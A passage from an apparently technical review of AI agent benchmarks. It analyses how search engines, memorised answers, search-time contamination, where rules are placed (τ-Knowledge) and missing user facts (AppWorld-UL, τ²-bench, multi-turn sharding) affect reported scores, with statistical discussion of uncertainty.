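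Both assumptions are also wrong. Agents sometimes succeed without the evidence, as *LiveBrowseComp* showed by deleting all the evidence documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and letting six newer models search the rest. This is a no-information baseline with the search tool still switched on. On average, the models got 6.2% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. With that figure in place of zero, the estimate for keyword search becomes

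(0.1458 − 0.062) / (0.9349 − 0.062) = 0.096

GPT-4.1 is an older model and had only one attempt, so its own baseline may be lower.

The other assumption fails because finding a document is different from having it in the prompt. The search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, perhaps 400 words. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer wasn't in that part of any gold document. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score with embedding search rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Under the simple division, that whole gain would count as better finding, though much of it may have come from reading more of the same documents. A searching agent also has to separate the evidence from near-matches, which the annotators had already done in the supplied condition.

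So when GPT-4.1 had to search, its chance of success after finding the evidence was probably well below 93%. If that chance was 60%, and the model never succeeded without the evidence, the finding rate with keyword search would be 24%. The two errors shift the estimate in opposite directions, so a range of about 10% to 24% reflects the uncertainty better than 15.6%.

### The search engine as a confounder

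Switching to embedding search, with nothing else changed, more than doubled GPT-4.1's score and raised the score of every other model that Chen and colleagues tested. GPT-5 went from 55.9% to 70.1%, and Claude Opus 4 from 15.5% to 36.1%. Most of the commercial models also made slightly fewer searches with the better engine.

The search engine affects some models' scores more than others, so it can change which model ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 4.5 points with keyword search but lost to it by 6.8 points with embedding search.

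The live web has the same problem. OpenRouter kept the model fixed and switched between commercial search engines, allowing up to 25 turns of searching:

| Search engine | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 89.0% | 82.4% | 74.0% |
| Parallel | 86.3% | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Exa | 82.2% | 77.8% | 68.4% |

Claude Opus 5 with Exa does about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity, so a worse search engine can erase a lead of more than six points. By comparison, the leading models in OpenAI's table are about one point apart. The search budget can also change which model leads. With Perplexity, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 46.3% to 35.8% when each had a single turn of searching, but Claude Opus 5 led at 25 turns.

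Some of these differences may be noise. The runs covered different numbers of questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna's run with Perplexity had only 100. OpenRouter let the models read only excerpts from search results, which makes its scores lower than those of agents that can open pages.

An agent can do without a search engine. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the BrowseComp-Plus files directly with command-line tools such as grep, which finds exact strings of text. It scored 80.0%, compared with 69.0% with embedding search, and the whole run cost $1,016 instead of $1,440. Part of the gain may come from Claude Code, the harness the direct-search agent ran in, which has its own ways of managing long tasks.

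Li and colleagues found that the agent got more out of the documents it reached, because it could search for a precise phrase, read the lines around it and search again from there. Reaching more gold documents was not the main source of the advantage. This complicates the identity, in which finding and using are separate stages, because a change of search tool can raise P(success | found) as well as P(found).

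### Answers the model already knows

OpenAI distributes BrowseComp in encrypted form with a canary string, a marker that helps developers keep the questions out of training data. But a model can still answer a question that was not in its training data. If that data included enough about comics, for example, the model may answer "Plastic Man" without searching.

*LiveBrowseComp* measured this by taking away all the tools. The six models still answered between 20.4% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 44.5% (MiniMax M2.5) of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. With tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 69.8% and MiniMax M2.5 reached 73.0% on the same measure. Search added 49 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 29 for MiniMax M2.5, a difference that their similar scores with tools don't show.

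A model with tools can still rely on memory. In more than half of the searches on BrowseComp-Plus, the key information in the query first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved, so the agents were often searching to check a guess.

When the evidence was missing from the collection, the agents scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. The paper suggests that the agents depend on search to confirm what they already believe, and go wrong when it can't. That may be too harsh, because an agent that finds no support for its guess, and dozens of pages that seem to suggest other answers, has some reason to drop the guess. Under either interpretation, the score without tools is a poor substitute for P(success | not found), because an agent that searches without finding the evidence behaves differently from one that never searched.

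One remedy is to ask about things that happened after the model's training. The paper's own benchmark has 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the questions were compiled, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new benchmark.

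Harder questions don't seem to explain the drop. People who worked on both sets, sometimes for two hours or more, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. But the new questions will become less useful as later models train on pages about those same events. The section on SWE-bench discusses a similar problem with memory in tests of coding agents.

### Answers that turn up during the search

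An agent's web search may also return material from the test itself, or something very close to it, that reveals the answer. Han and colleagues at Scale AI named this *search-time contamination* in 2025. They looked for it by checking whether search results included pages from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that this check misses answers on forums, study sites and question banks. It can also raise false alarms, since a page about a benchmark may not contain its answers. They distinguish three kinds of leak: search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source text, and pages that contain both the question and the correct answer.

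They tested six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba. The agent retrieved the answers to anywhere from about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA to 24% of those in MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied. The commercial agent Gemini Deep Research also visited a page with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another old set.

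Despite those rates, they estimated that the effect on overall scores was at most 4%, partly because the agent could often have answered anyway. On MedMCQA it scored 87.3% overall, and 97.5% on questions where it retrieved the answer but not a close copy of the question's wording.

The inflation is hard to measure because leaks don't occur at random. MedMCQA questions whose searches turned up pages related to the benchmark had a lower success rate than the others, 86.1% against 90.2%. Hard questions may lead to longer searches, which give the agent more chances to find such a page. This result casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the groups they compare are about equally difficult.

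BrowseComp has also had leaks. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found some BrowseComp answers in unintended ways, and lowered two published scores by 0.24 points each.

### Live web or frozen documents

A frozen document set solves several of these problems. Pages stay the same, everyone can use the same search engine, and the agent can't reach a page that lists the benchmark's answers unless the collection includes one. But the model can still answer from memory. Tests without tools gave similar results on BrowseComp-Plus, where MiniMax M2.5 again answered 44.5% of the questions.

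Freezing can also change the scores a great deal. Zhu and colleagues ran two other research benchmarks in the same harness, once on the live web and once with saved copies of the reference pages:

| Benchmark | Model | Live | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
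| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites blocked the agent, and others returned enough advertisements and menus to use up its token budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B processed 127,000 tokens per task on the live web, compared with 17,000 on the saved pages.

Zhu and colleagues rightly warn against attributing the whole difference to an unreliable web. They built the frozen version by downloading the benchmarks' own reference sources and checking the copies by hand. This removes dead links but also most of the searching, making the test somewhat closer to a supplied-information condition. BrowseComp-Plus keeps more of the difficulty because of its hard negatives.

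None of these sources compares BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus under matched conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.3% on the live web in the *LiveBrowseComp* runs and 69.0% with embedding search in Li and colleagues' runs on the frozen set. The scores are close, but the harnesses, search tools and questions all differed.

A frozen set is also much smaller than the web. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding educational web pages until they had 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times the original number. Embedding search still beat keyword search, and they concluded that the original set was large enough. But embedding search's advantage shrank, falling from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B. They ran this check on only two models, both of which made fewer than two searches per question in the original tests, so it is weak evidence about agents that search 20 times.

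The frozen set is better for comparing models or search tools, because a difference of a few points on the live web could have many other causes. It is less suitable for predicting how well a research assistant will work, because coping with dead links, blocked pages and outdated information is part of that job. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, test their search harness only on frozen collections and acknowledge that this leaves out how the live web changes. Two of their collections are far larger than the original. One has six million Wikipedia articles and 232 questions. The other has 553 million documents but only 57 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 1.8 points.

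## τ-Knowledge: bank rules in the prompt, in a searchable library, or nowhere

Like BrowseComp-Plus, τ-Knowledge tests agents on a fixed set of documents. Its documents contain a bank's rules, and the agent must not only find the relevant rules but also apply them to a customer's accounts.

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-Knowledge in March 2026 as an extension of τ-bench. The older τ-bench domains cover an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Each domain has a single policy file, which goes into the system prompt. The agent has to look up orders or bookings and talk to a simulated customer, but it doesn't have to search for the rules.

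*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a banking domain that puts an invented bank's policy in 698 short documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens, instead of in the prompt. Some documents describe products and fees, and others give internal procedures, such as what to do when a customer wants to close a credit card. The system prompt keeps only general guidance, such as requiring customers to confirm two of four personal details before the agent opens their records.

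The agent starts with 14 tools and can unlock another 51 that the documents also mention. To unlock one, it has to give the exact name, such as "get_closure_reason_history_8293", and the digits at the end make the name almost impossible to guess. An agent that misses a document may therefore lack both the rule and the tool it needs.

The 97 tasks each need 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. A program compares the final state of the bank's database with the correct one, and there is no partial credit.

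### A dispute and a credit limit

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a card transaction and get a higher credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for limit increases while a dispute is pending, so, according to Shi and colleagues, the agent must get the dispute resolved before it submits the request. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* adds that the agent has to chain several procedures described only in the library and later refuse a customer's claim that contradicts the policy.

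The difficulty of this task depends on where the rule about pending disputes is. If the agent has to search, it may look up the dispute procedure, follow it, and read about credit limits only afterwards, when the dispute is already pending. The customer's request gives no sign that the agent should read about credit limits before acting on the dispute. If the prompt contains only the documents for this task, the agent sees both policies before it acts, but it still has to notice that one affects the other. If the prompt contains the whole library, the agent has to find the rule among 698 documents. With no documents, the agent knows neither the rule nor the names of the tools.

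In another task, the customer asks to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account, and it won't open the new savings account unless the customer has held another account for at least 14 days. These rules are in separate documents, and together they require the agent to open both new accounts before closing the old ones.

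Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them. Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failed runs by cause. Ordering mistakes made up about 5%, and inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions made up about 23%.

### The same tasks with the rules in different places

Shi and colleagues ran each task four times in each condition. The file terminal in the table below lets the agent explore the documents with commands such as grep. The embedding search uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B, as in BrowseComp-Plus. All models used high reasoning settings unless noted in the table. A dash means the paper gives no score.

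| Model | No documents | Whole library in prompt | Keyword search | Embedding search | File terminal | Needed documents in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3% | – | 17.8% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 16.8% | 17.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 11.9% | 24.5% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | – | – | 9.5% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 15.7% |
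| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 11.1% | 13.7% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 8.8% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |

The paper gives average scores of 32.18% with the needed documents supplied, 19.20% with the terminal, and about 17% with either keyword or embedding search. The six rows above instead average 31.9% with the needed documents and 20.1% with the terminal. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the conditions rank in the same order.

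Only the placement of the rules and tool descriptions varied between conditions. The customer's records always stayed in the database, and the simulated customer still had to tell the agent what they wanted, so the test remains environment-driven even when the needed documents are in the prompt.

With no documents, the average score was about 2%. Two of the 97 tasks only check that the agent doesn't make something up when the information is missing, so an agent that passed just those two would score 2.1%. P(success | not found) is therefore close to zero, unlike in τ-bench's airline tasks. This is partly because an agent that correctly guesses the bank's policy usually still can't carry it out without knowing the tool names.

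Even with the needed documents in the prompt, the best model failed 60% of its attempts. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks had confirmed that those documents were sufficient. In one task, the customer wants the highest interest on savings. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take out a particular credit card. Many agents recommended that combination, even though other savings accounts pay more without the bonus. Mistakes by the simulated customer explain few of the failures. Annotators checked 194 conversations and found only four in which it made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task.

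### Supplying everything and supplying what is needed

GPT-5.2 did about twice as well when it had to search the library as when the whole library was in its prompt. Gemini 3 Flash did more than twice as well with search, and Gemini 3 Pro did only slightly better. The comparison left out Claude Opus 4.5 because the library didn't fit into its context window.

Setting P(found) to 1 greatly overestimates it when the prompt is 195,000 tokens long. GPT-5.2 passed 32.7% of attempts when the prompt contained only the needed documents, and 11.9% when it also contained the other documents.

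The two setups also differ in pass^2, the chance that a model passes the same task in two separate attempts. With only the needed documents, GPT-5.2 had a pass^2 of 24.2%, so it mostly passed the same tasks again. With the whole library, its pass^2 was 2.2%. If every task had the same 11.9% chance of success, pass^2 would have been 0.119², or 1.4%, so GPT-5.2's few successes with the whole library were spread over the tasks almost at random.

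Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores to *distractors*, documents that look relevant but don't help with the task. For example, one customer wants a business checking account and a business savings account, each meeting several requirements. Three accounts of each type qualify, and the bank's current promotion decides between them. But the library contains four promotion notices, two of which expired two days before the conversation.

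The length of the prompt could also be the cause. Padding the needed documents with 190,000 tokens of unrelated text would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

With search, the agent avoids reading much of this material. Each search returns ten documents, and GPT-5.2 made about 17 embedding searches per task. Even if no document came up twice, it would have read about 48,000 tokens, or a quarter of the library. The agent also reads the results with a particular question in mind.

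When researchers supply only the needed documents, they do the selecting for the agent. It gets both the rules and the information that it can ignore the rest of the library. At the average document length, 18.6 documents come to about 5,200 tokens, less than 3% of the library.

The selection can also hint at the solution. In one task, a customer asks to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The agent should collect the outstanding balance of $75, ask why the customer wants to leave, and offer to waive the fee for a year, which the bank does for customers of at least two years. The simulated customer doesn't know about the waiver and has instructions not to ask for it. An agent that has to search for the rules might look up how to close a card and then close it. An agent that starts with the bank's customer-retention procedure in its prompt has a strong clue that the task involves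 more than closing the card.

TravelPlanner and BrowseComp-Plus also supplied only selected facts. In all three benchmarks, the gap between the supplied and search conditions reflects the difficulty of both finding the facts and recognising which ones matter. τ-Knowledge is unusual in having a third condition, which gives the agent all the facts without selecting the relevant ones. The three models tested in that condition scored 21 to 28 points higher when given only the documents they needed.

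### A different leader

Claude Opus 4.5 came first and GPT-5.2 came fifth out of six when the needed documents were supplied. GPT-5.2 came first when the models had to find the documents themselves, whether by keyword search, embedding search or the terminal. Someone choosing a model for a help desk would therefore make a different choice depending on which condition they used.

With keyword search, Claude Opus 4.5 passed fewer tasks than GPT-5.2 even though it found more of the documents in half as many searches. The paper reports recall of 59% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 44% for GPT-5.2, so better retrieval does not explain GPT-5.2's higher pass rate.

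Dividing the score with search by the score with the documents supplied, as for BrowseComp-Plus, gives these estimates of P(found) for keyword search:

GPT-5.2: 0.245 / 0.327 = 0.75 (recall 0.44)

Claude Opus 4.5: 0.178 / 0.397 = 0.45 (recall 0.59)

The models rank in opposite orders on the two measures, probably because at least one of them does worse with documents it has to find than with documents in its prompt. Claude Opus 4.5's performance may drop more than GPT-5.2's when the rules appear a few at a time during a conversation, mixed with irrelevant search results.

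Recall is also a crude measure because it counts every document equally. Missing the one document about pending disputes can make the agent fail a task, even though missing several others may do no harm. GPT-5.2 passed about a quarter of the tasks while finding, on average, fewer than half of the supposedly essential documents. Either it did best on tasks with few documents, or some of the documents weren't essential in practice.

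Speed also matters to a waiting customer. With the terminal, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored within a point of each other, but GPT-5.2 took 26 minutes per task, compared with three for Claude Opus 4.5.

### What 97 tasks can show

Suppose a model that succeeds 25% of the time tries each of 97 tasks once. The standard error of its score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 97) = 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 16% to 34%, which covers 12 of the 18 search scores in the table.

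Running each task four times helps less than one might expect. Some tasks are much harder than others, so four attempts at one task tell us less than single attempts at four different tasks. If p is the success rate and q is pass^2, the standard error with four attempts per task is

√( [(q − p²) + (p − q)/4] / 97 )

The term q − p² measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and (p − q)/4 measures the remaining luck within a task. For GPT-5.2 with embedding search, p is 0.247 and q is 0.170, so the standard error is 3.6 points. More attempts would shrink only the luck term. Even unlimited attempts would leave a standard error of about 3.4 points, because the 97 tasks are a sample of what customers might ask.

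A *paired comparison* partly solves this problem by measuring the difference between two agents' scores on each task. Both agents tend to fail the hard tasks, so much of the variation cancels.

Suppose agent A passes 24 of the 97 tasks and agent B passes 17, a difference of 7.2 points. If the two agents had tried different sets of tasks, the standard error of that difference would be 5.8 points, and the result could easily be chance. Now suppose they tried the same tasks and both passed 14 of them. Agent A alone passed 10, and agent B alone passed 3. The other 84 tasks say nothing about which agent is better. The standard error is now

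√(10 + 3 − 7²/97) / 97 = 0.036

or 3.6 points. The difference is about twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Shi and colleagues used a paired *bootstrap*. They took the difference in success rate for every combination of model and task, drew random samples from these differences 1,000 times, and counted how often the average had the opposite sign. Supplying the needed documents led to significantly higher success rates than every kind of search (p < 0.001). The terminal also beat keyword and embedding search, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.013, while those two did not differ significantly from each other.

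The result for the terminal is weaker than its p-values suggest. The method treats six models' results on one task as six independent pieces of evidence, but a task that favors the terminal for one model will probably favor it for several. An advantage of two or three points could depend on a handful of such tasks. The gap of 13 to 15 points between supplying the documents and searching for them is much more reliable.

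The paper reports no significance test for the whole-library condition, but the formula above gives a rough check. With the whole library in the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 12.9 points lower than with embedding search, a loss about three times its standard error even without pairing. Gemini 3 Flash's loss also looks real. Gemini 3 Pro's loss of two to five points could be chance, so the claim that searching beats having everything in the prompt rests on two models.

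The change of leader is less certain. Across the paper's set-ups combined, GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was not significant (p = 0.072). Claude Opus 4.5 led by 7.0 points when the models were given the needed documents and trailed by 6.7 with keyword search, a swing of 13.7 points. The standard error of that swing is about 7.6 points without pairing, and pairing would probably reduce it, so the swing is more likely real than not. With the terminal, GPT-5.2 led by only 0.8 points, well within the noise.

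### Later scores

Sierra has since tested 11 newer model variants, giving each of them keyword search, embedding search and a terminal together. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 37.4%, and passed 20.6% of the tasks in all four attempts. It made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% on the older airline tasks with the policy in the prompt, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The 42-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the rules, because the tasks are also different. The March results suggest that the banking tasks are harder wherever the rules are, since no model then passed even 40% of them with the right documents in its prompt.

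In December 2026, the three highest scores on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, were 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. Each model tries every task five times, for a total of 485 attempts, so first and third place are about four successes apart.

The rise reflects changes to the test as well as better models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a set-up with keyword search, grep, and GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulated customer, whereas Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the customer. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to Sierra's corrected tasks and to a grader that fixed errors in judging runs that went off course and then recovered. Some of the failures in March, including some where the needed documents were supplied, may therefore have been grading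 errors.

All these newer scores come from agents that search. Nobody seems to have published results for the same models with the needed documents or the whole library in the prompt, so it is unclear whether the rise since March comes from better searching, better use of the rules, or both. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a free version of the benchmark, does include settings for the whole library and for no documents.

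## AppWorld-UL and τ²-bench: facts that only the user has

In τ-Knowledge, an agent could find every bank rule by searching. Other facts, such as which of several shirts a customer wants to return, aren't in any document. The agent has to notice that it is missing such a fact, ask the user for it, and act on the answer.

AppWorld-UL, which Chen and colleagues released in July 2026, has 516 tasks of this kind. They built it from AppWorld, an earlier benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, such as Amazon, Spotify and Venmo, and gives the agent about 475 functions for using them. In the original AppWorld tasks, the instruction and the apps contain everything the agent needs. Chen and colleagues rewrote these tasks so that the agent also needs something from the user.

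### Three kinds of gap

Chen and colleagues call a goal *underspecified* if the agent has to ask which of several things the user means, as in the shirt return. Suppose the user also wants the shirt in a larger size. If that size is sold out, the goal is *infeasible*, and the agent has to say so and ask what the user wants instead. If the price has gone up and the user wanted to know before paying, the goal *requires confirmation*.

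The team created these gaps by editing the instruction, the apps' databases or the grader. Because they knew exactly what they had removed, they could list it as questions and answers for the simulated user. Each task has a solution program that uses these answers to pass the grader, so no task depends on a fact that appears only in the grader. Designing, building and checking each rewrite took about six hours.

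Of the 516 tasks, 306 have one kind of gap and 210 combine two or three. In one combined task, the user wants to return a recent Amazon order but has several. When the agent asks which, the user says to return the last 32. The agent points out that there are fewer than 32, and the user corrects the number to four. Two of the products are gift-wrapped, and the user had asked to be told about gift-wrapped products first. The user decides to keep the socks and return the ukulele.

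Some tasks also check that the agent doesn't ask needlessly. In one, the user wants a coffee maker for up to $170 and the shop has two that qualify, so the agent should buy either one without asking.

### With the answers supplied or refused

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the tasks in three conditions. In the default condition, the agent could get the answers by asking the simulated user. In the supplied-information condition, the prompt contained the whole list of questions and answers. In the no-information baseline, the simulated user refused to tell the agent anything.

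| Gap | Answers refused | Answers available by asking | Answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |
| Infeasible | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Confirmation | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Two or three kinds | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% |
| All tasks | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% |

In the middle column, unlike the other two, a run counts as a success only if the agent also asked every question on the list, so an agent that guessed the right shirt without asking would fail. Without this requirement, the success rate must be at least 41.8% and is probably below 50%. Even if all the other runs had missed a question and had succeeded as often as the runs in which the user refused to answer, they would add only 0.582 × 0.128, or about 7 points. Chen and colleagues also report that successful runs had asked all the expected questions, which would put the rate very close to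 41.8%. Supplying the answers therefore added between 29 and 36 points.

The infeasible and underspecified tasks each have exactly one question on the list. For these tasks, the published share of expected questions that an agent asked is also the share of tasks in which it asked, which gives a direct measurement of P(found) from the first section's identity. Dividing the strict success rate by this share gives the success rate after asking:

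| Model | Underspecified: asked | Succeeded after asking | Infeasible: asked | Succeeded after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 81% | 81.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.0% | 75% | 80.4% | 77% |
| GLM 5.1 | 44.1% | 82% | 72.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.0% | 56% | 81.4% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.0% | 53% | 80.4% | 43% |

When GPT-5.5 asked the user for the missing facts, it did nearly as well as when its prompt included them (75% against 83%, and 77% against 80%). Its main problem on underspecified tasks was that it asked in only half of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked about as often but did much worse with the answers it got.

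All five models asked far more often when the goal was infeasible, probably because an infeasible request tends to produce some sign of trouble. In one task, the user gives an email address that doesn't exist, and the mail app returns an error. But when the user asks for "the workout note" and there are two, the agent can attach either one without getting an error. It may pick the right one, which helps explain why underspecified tasks had the highest success rate when the user refused to answer.

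Scores also depend on the harness. The results above come from an agent that writes Python code to use the apps. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score with that harness, 48.6%, but scored 27.3% when it had to call the functions one by one.

Even with the answers in its prompt, GPT-5.5 passed fewer tasks than it did in the original AppWorld, where it scored 85.3%. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. First, some of the rewrites added work. In one, they moved the user's liked songs into a playlist called "favorite", so the agent has to find the playlist before it can read the songs. Second, the prompt splits the information between the instruction and the list of answers, and the agent has to combine them. The instruction still contains the user's original request, including any mistake in it. In the Amazon task, the list includes both the answer "32 orders" and the later correction to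 four.

### A user who also has to do things

The user in AppWorld-UL only answers questions. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), Sierra's successor to τ-bench, some users also have to act. The benchmark adds a telecom company whose customers call about phones that don't work. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 tools for operating the phone, such as checking the status bar or turning off airplane mode.

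If a customer has no mobile data, the cause may be a setting on the phone or a roaming option in the company's system. The agent can inspect the phone or change its settings only by talking the customer through the steps. A program then checks whether the phone works.

Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in three modes:

- In default mode, the agent has to work through the customer. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks and o4-mini solved 42%.
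- In no-user mode, there is no customer. The agent gets a ticket that describes the problem and what counts as solving it, and it controls the phone itself.
- In oracle-plan mode, the agent gets the full list of correct actions, but still has to get the customer to carry out their part.

GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower in default mode than in no-user mode, and o4-mini 25 points lower. That puts their no-user scores at about 52% and 67%.

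The drops of 18 and 25 points measure the total effect of working through another person, not just the effect of where the information is. In no-user mode, the agent also gets the customer's tools and a written statement of the goal, and it doesn't have to explain anything. The state of the phone still isn't in the prompt, so the agent has to check it with a tool. In the notation of the first section, the facts move from K to S₀, not to I.

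Agents' scores also depend partly on who the simulated customer is. Agents tended to do better with 41-year-old office administrators who use their phones every day than with 64-year-old retired librarians who get flustered by technical terms.

The number of actions a task needed also affected scores. On tasks that needed few actions, the no-user scores were 30 to 40 points higher than the default ones. On longer tasks the gap shrank to less than 20 points, mainly because default scores were close to zero when a task needed more than seven actions.

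Giving the agent the correct plan raised both models' scores above those in the default mode, and helped o4-mini more. Barres and colleagues also tried a more detailed troubleshooting policy, which raised scores slightly in the default and no-user modes but lowered them for agents that already had the plan. They suspect that the two sets of instructions confused those agents.

Newer models have surpassed these results. Wizwand's *SOTA Agentic Tool-use benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that collects published scores, lists GPT-5.4 at 100% on the telecom tasks. A model that solves every task in default mode can't do better without the customer, so the gap must have closed for that model. Yet GPT-5.5 failed to ask the needed question in half of AppWorld-UL's underspecified tasks. One likely reason is that the telecom policy gives the steps for diagnosing a fault, so the agent knows what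 to ask about, whereas in AppWorld-UL it has to recognise for itself that something is missing.

### The same facts, one at a time

An agent that asks the user a question gets the answer partway through the task. Putting the answer in the prompt removes the need to ask, and it also gives the agent all the facts at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how much having all the facts at the start matters by itself.

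"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One is a word problem that asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Separate pieces give the question, the rate at which he makes snowballs, the target and the melting rate.

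In the *sharded* condition, a simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn. If the melting comes last, a model that answers as soon as it can will give three hours and then have to correct itself. The user keeps supplying pieces until none are left or the model gets the answer right, so the model doesn't need to ask. In the *concat* condition, the model gets the same reworded pieces as a list in a single message. This control shows whether splitting and rewording the instruction hurt performance.

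GPT-4.1's scores were typical:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces all at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across 15 models, scores with the list averaged 95.1% of the scores with the original instruction. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%. Lost or garbled information can explain only a small part of that drop, because the list contained the same pieces.

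In the identity, P(found) is 1 for a model that reaches the end of the conversation, because by then it has every fact. The loss is in P(success | found), which depends on how the facts arrive. Most of these tasks require a single piece of text or code rather than a long series of actions, so the size of the drop may differ for agents.

The scoring favoured the multi-turn runs. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), explains that each conversation received the score of its best attempt, whereas a model given the whole instruction had only one attempt.

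Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the facts at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when the user gave one piece of information per turn and 76.6% when the user added a final message that listed everything. It averaged 90.9% when that list was the only message, so the earlier conversation lowered its score by about 14 points.

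Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies hurt its performance. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. The effect was concentrated in certain conversations. Among 237 that had gone badly, replacing a single reply improved the result in 63.7%. Some of those improvements must be luck, because the team tried about six replacements per conversation. But in a check on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, replacing replies helped more than rerunning the conversation unchanged.

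The problem is smaller in newer models but remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found a drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the drop depended on the model and the task. Models that did better with the complete instruction didn't necessarily do better when it came in pieces.

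Researchers disagree about the cause. Laban and colleagues stress that the models become unreliable, with the best and worst multi-turn runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models have the ability but misjudge what the user means. A training experiment gives this view some support. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to imitate their own single-turn answers when the facts came over several turns. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance without learning from any stronger model, so they mostly had the ability already.

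*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models on questions that required combining several documents. Retrieval improved the answers, but with every retrieval method, models still did worse on average when they got the question in pieces than when they got it all at once.

In AppWorld-UL, part of the gain from putting the answers in the prompt may come from the agent having them earlier, rather than from not having to ask for them. Chen and colleagues didn't test a condition in which the user volunteers each answer at the point where the agent should have asked, which would separate the two effects.

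### Seven versions of each task

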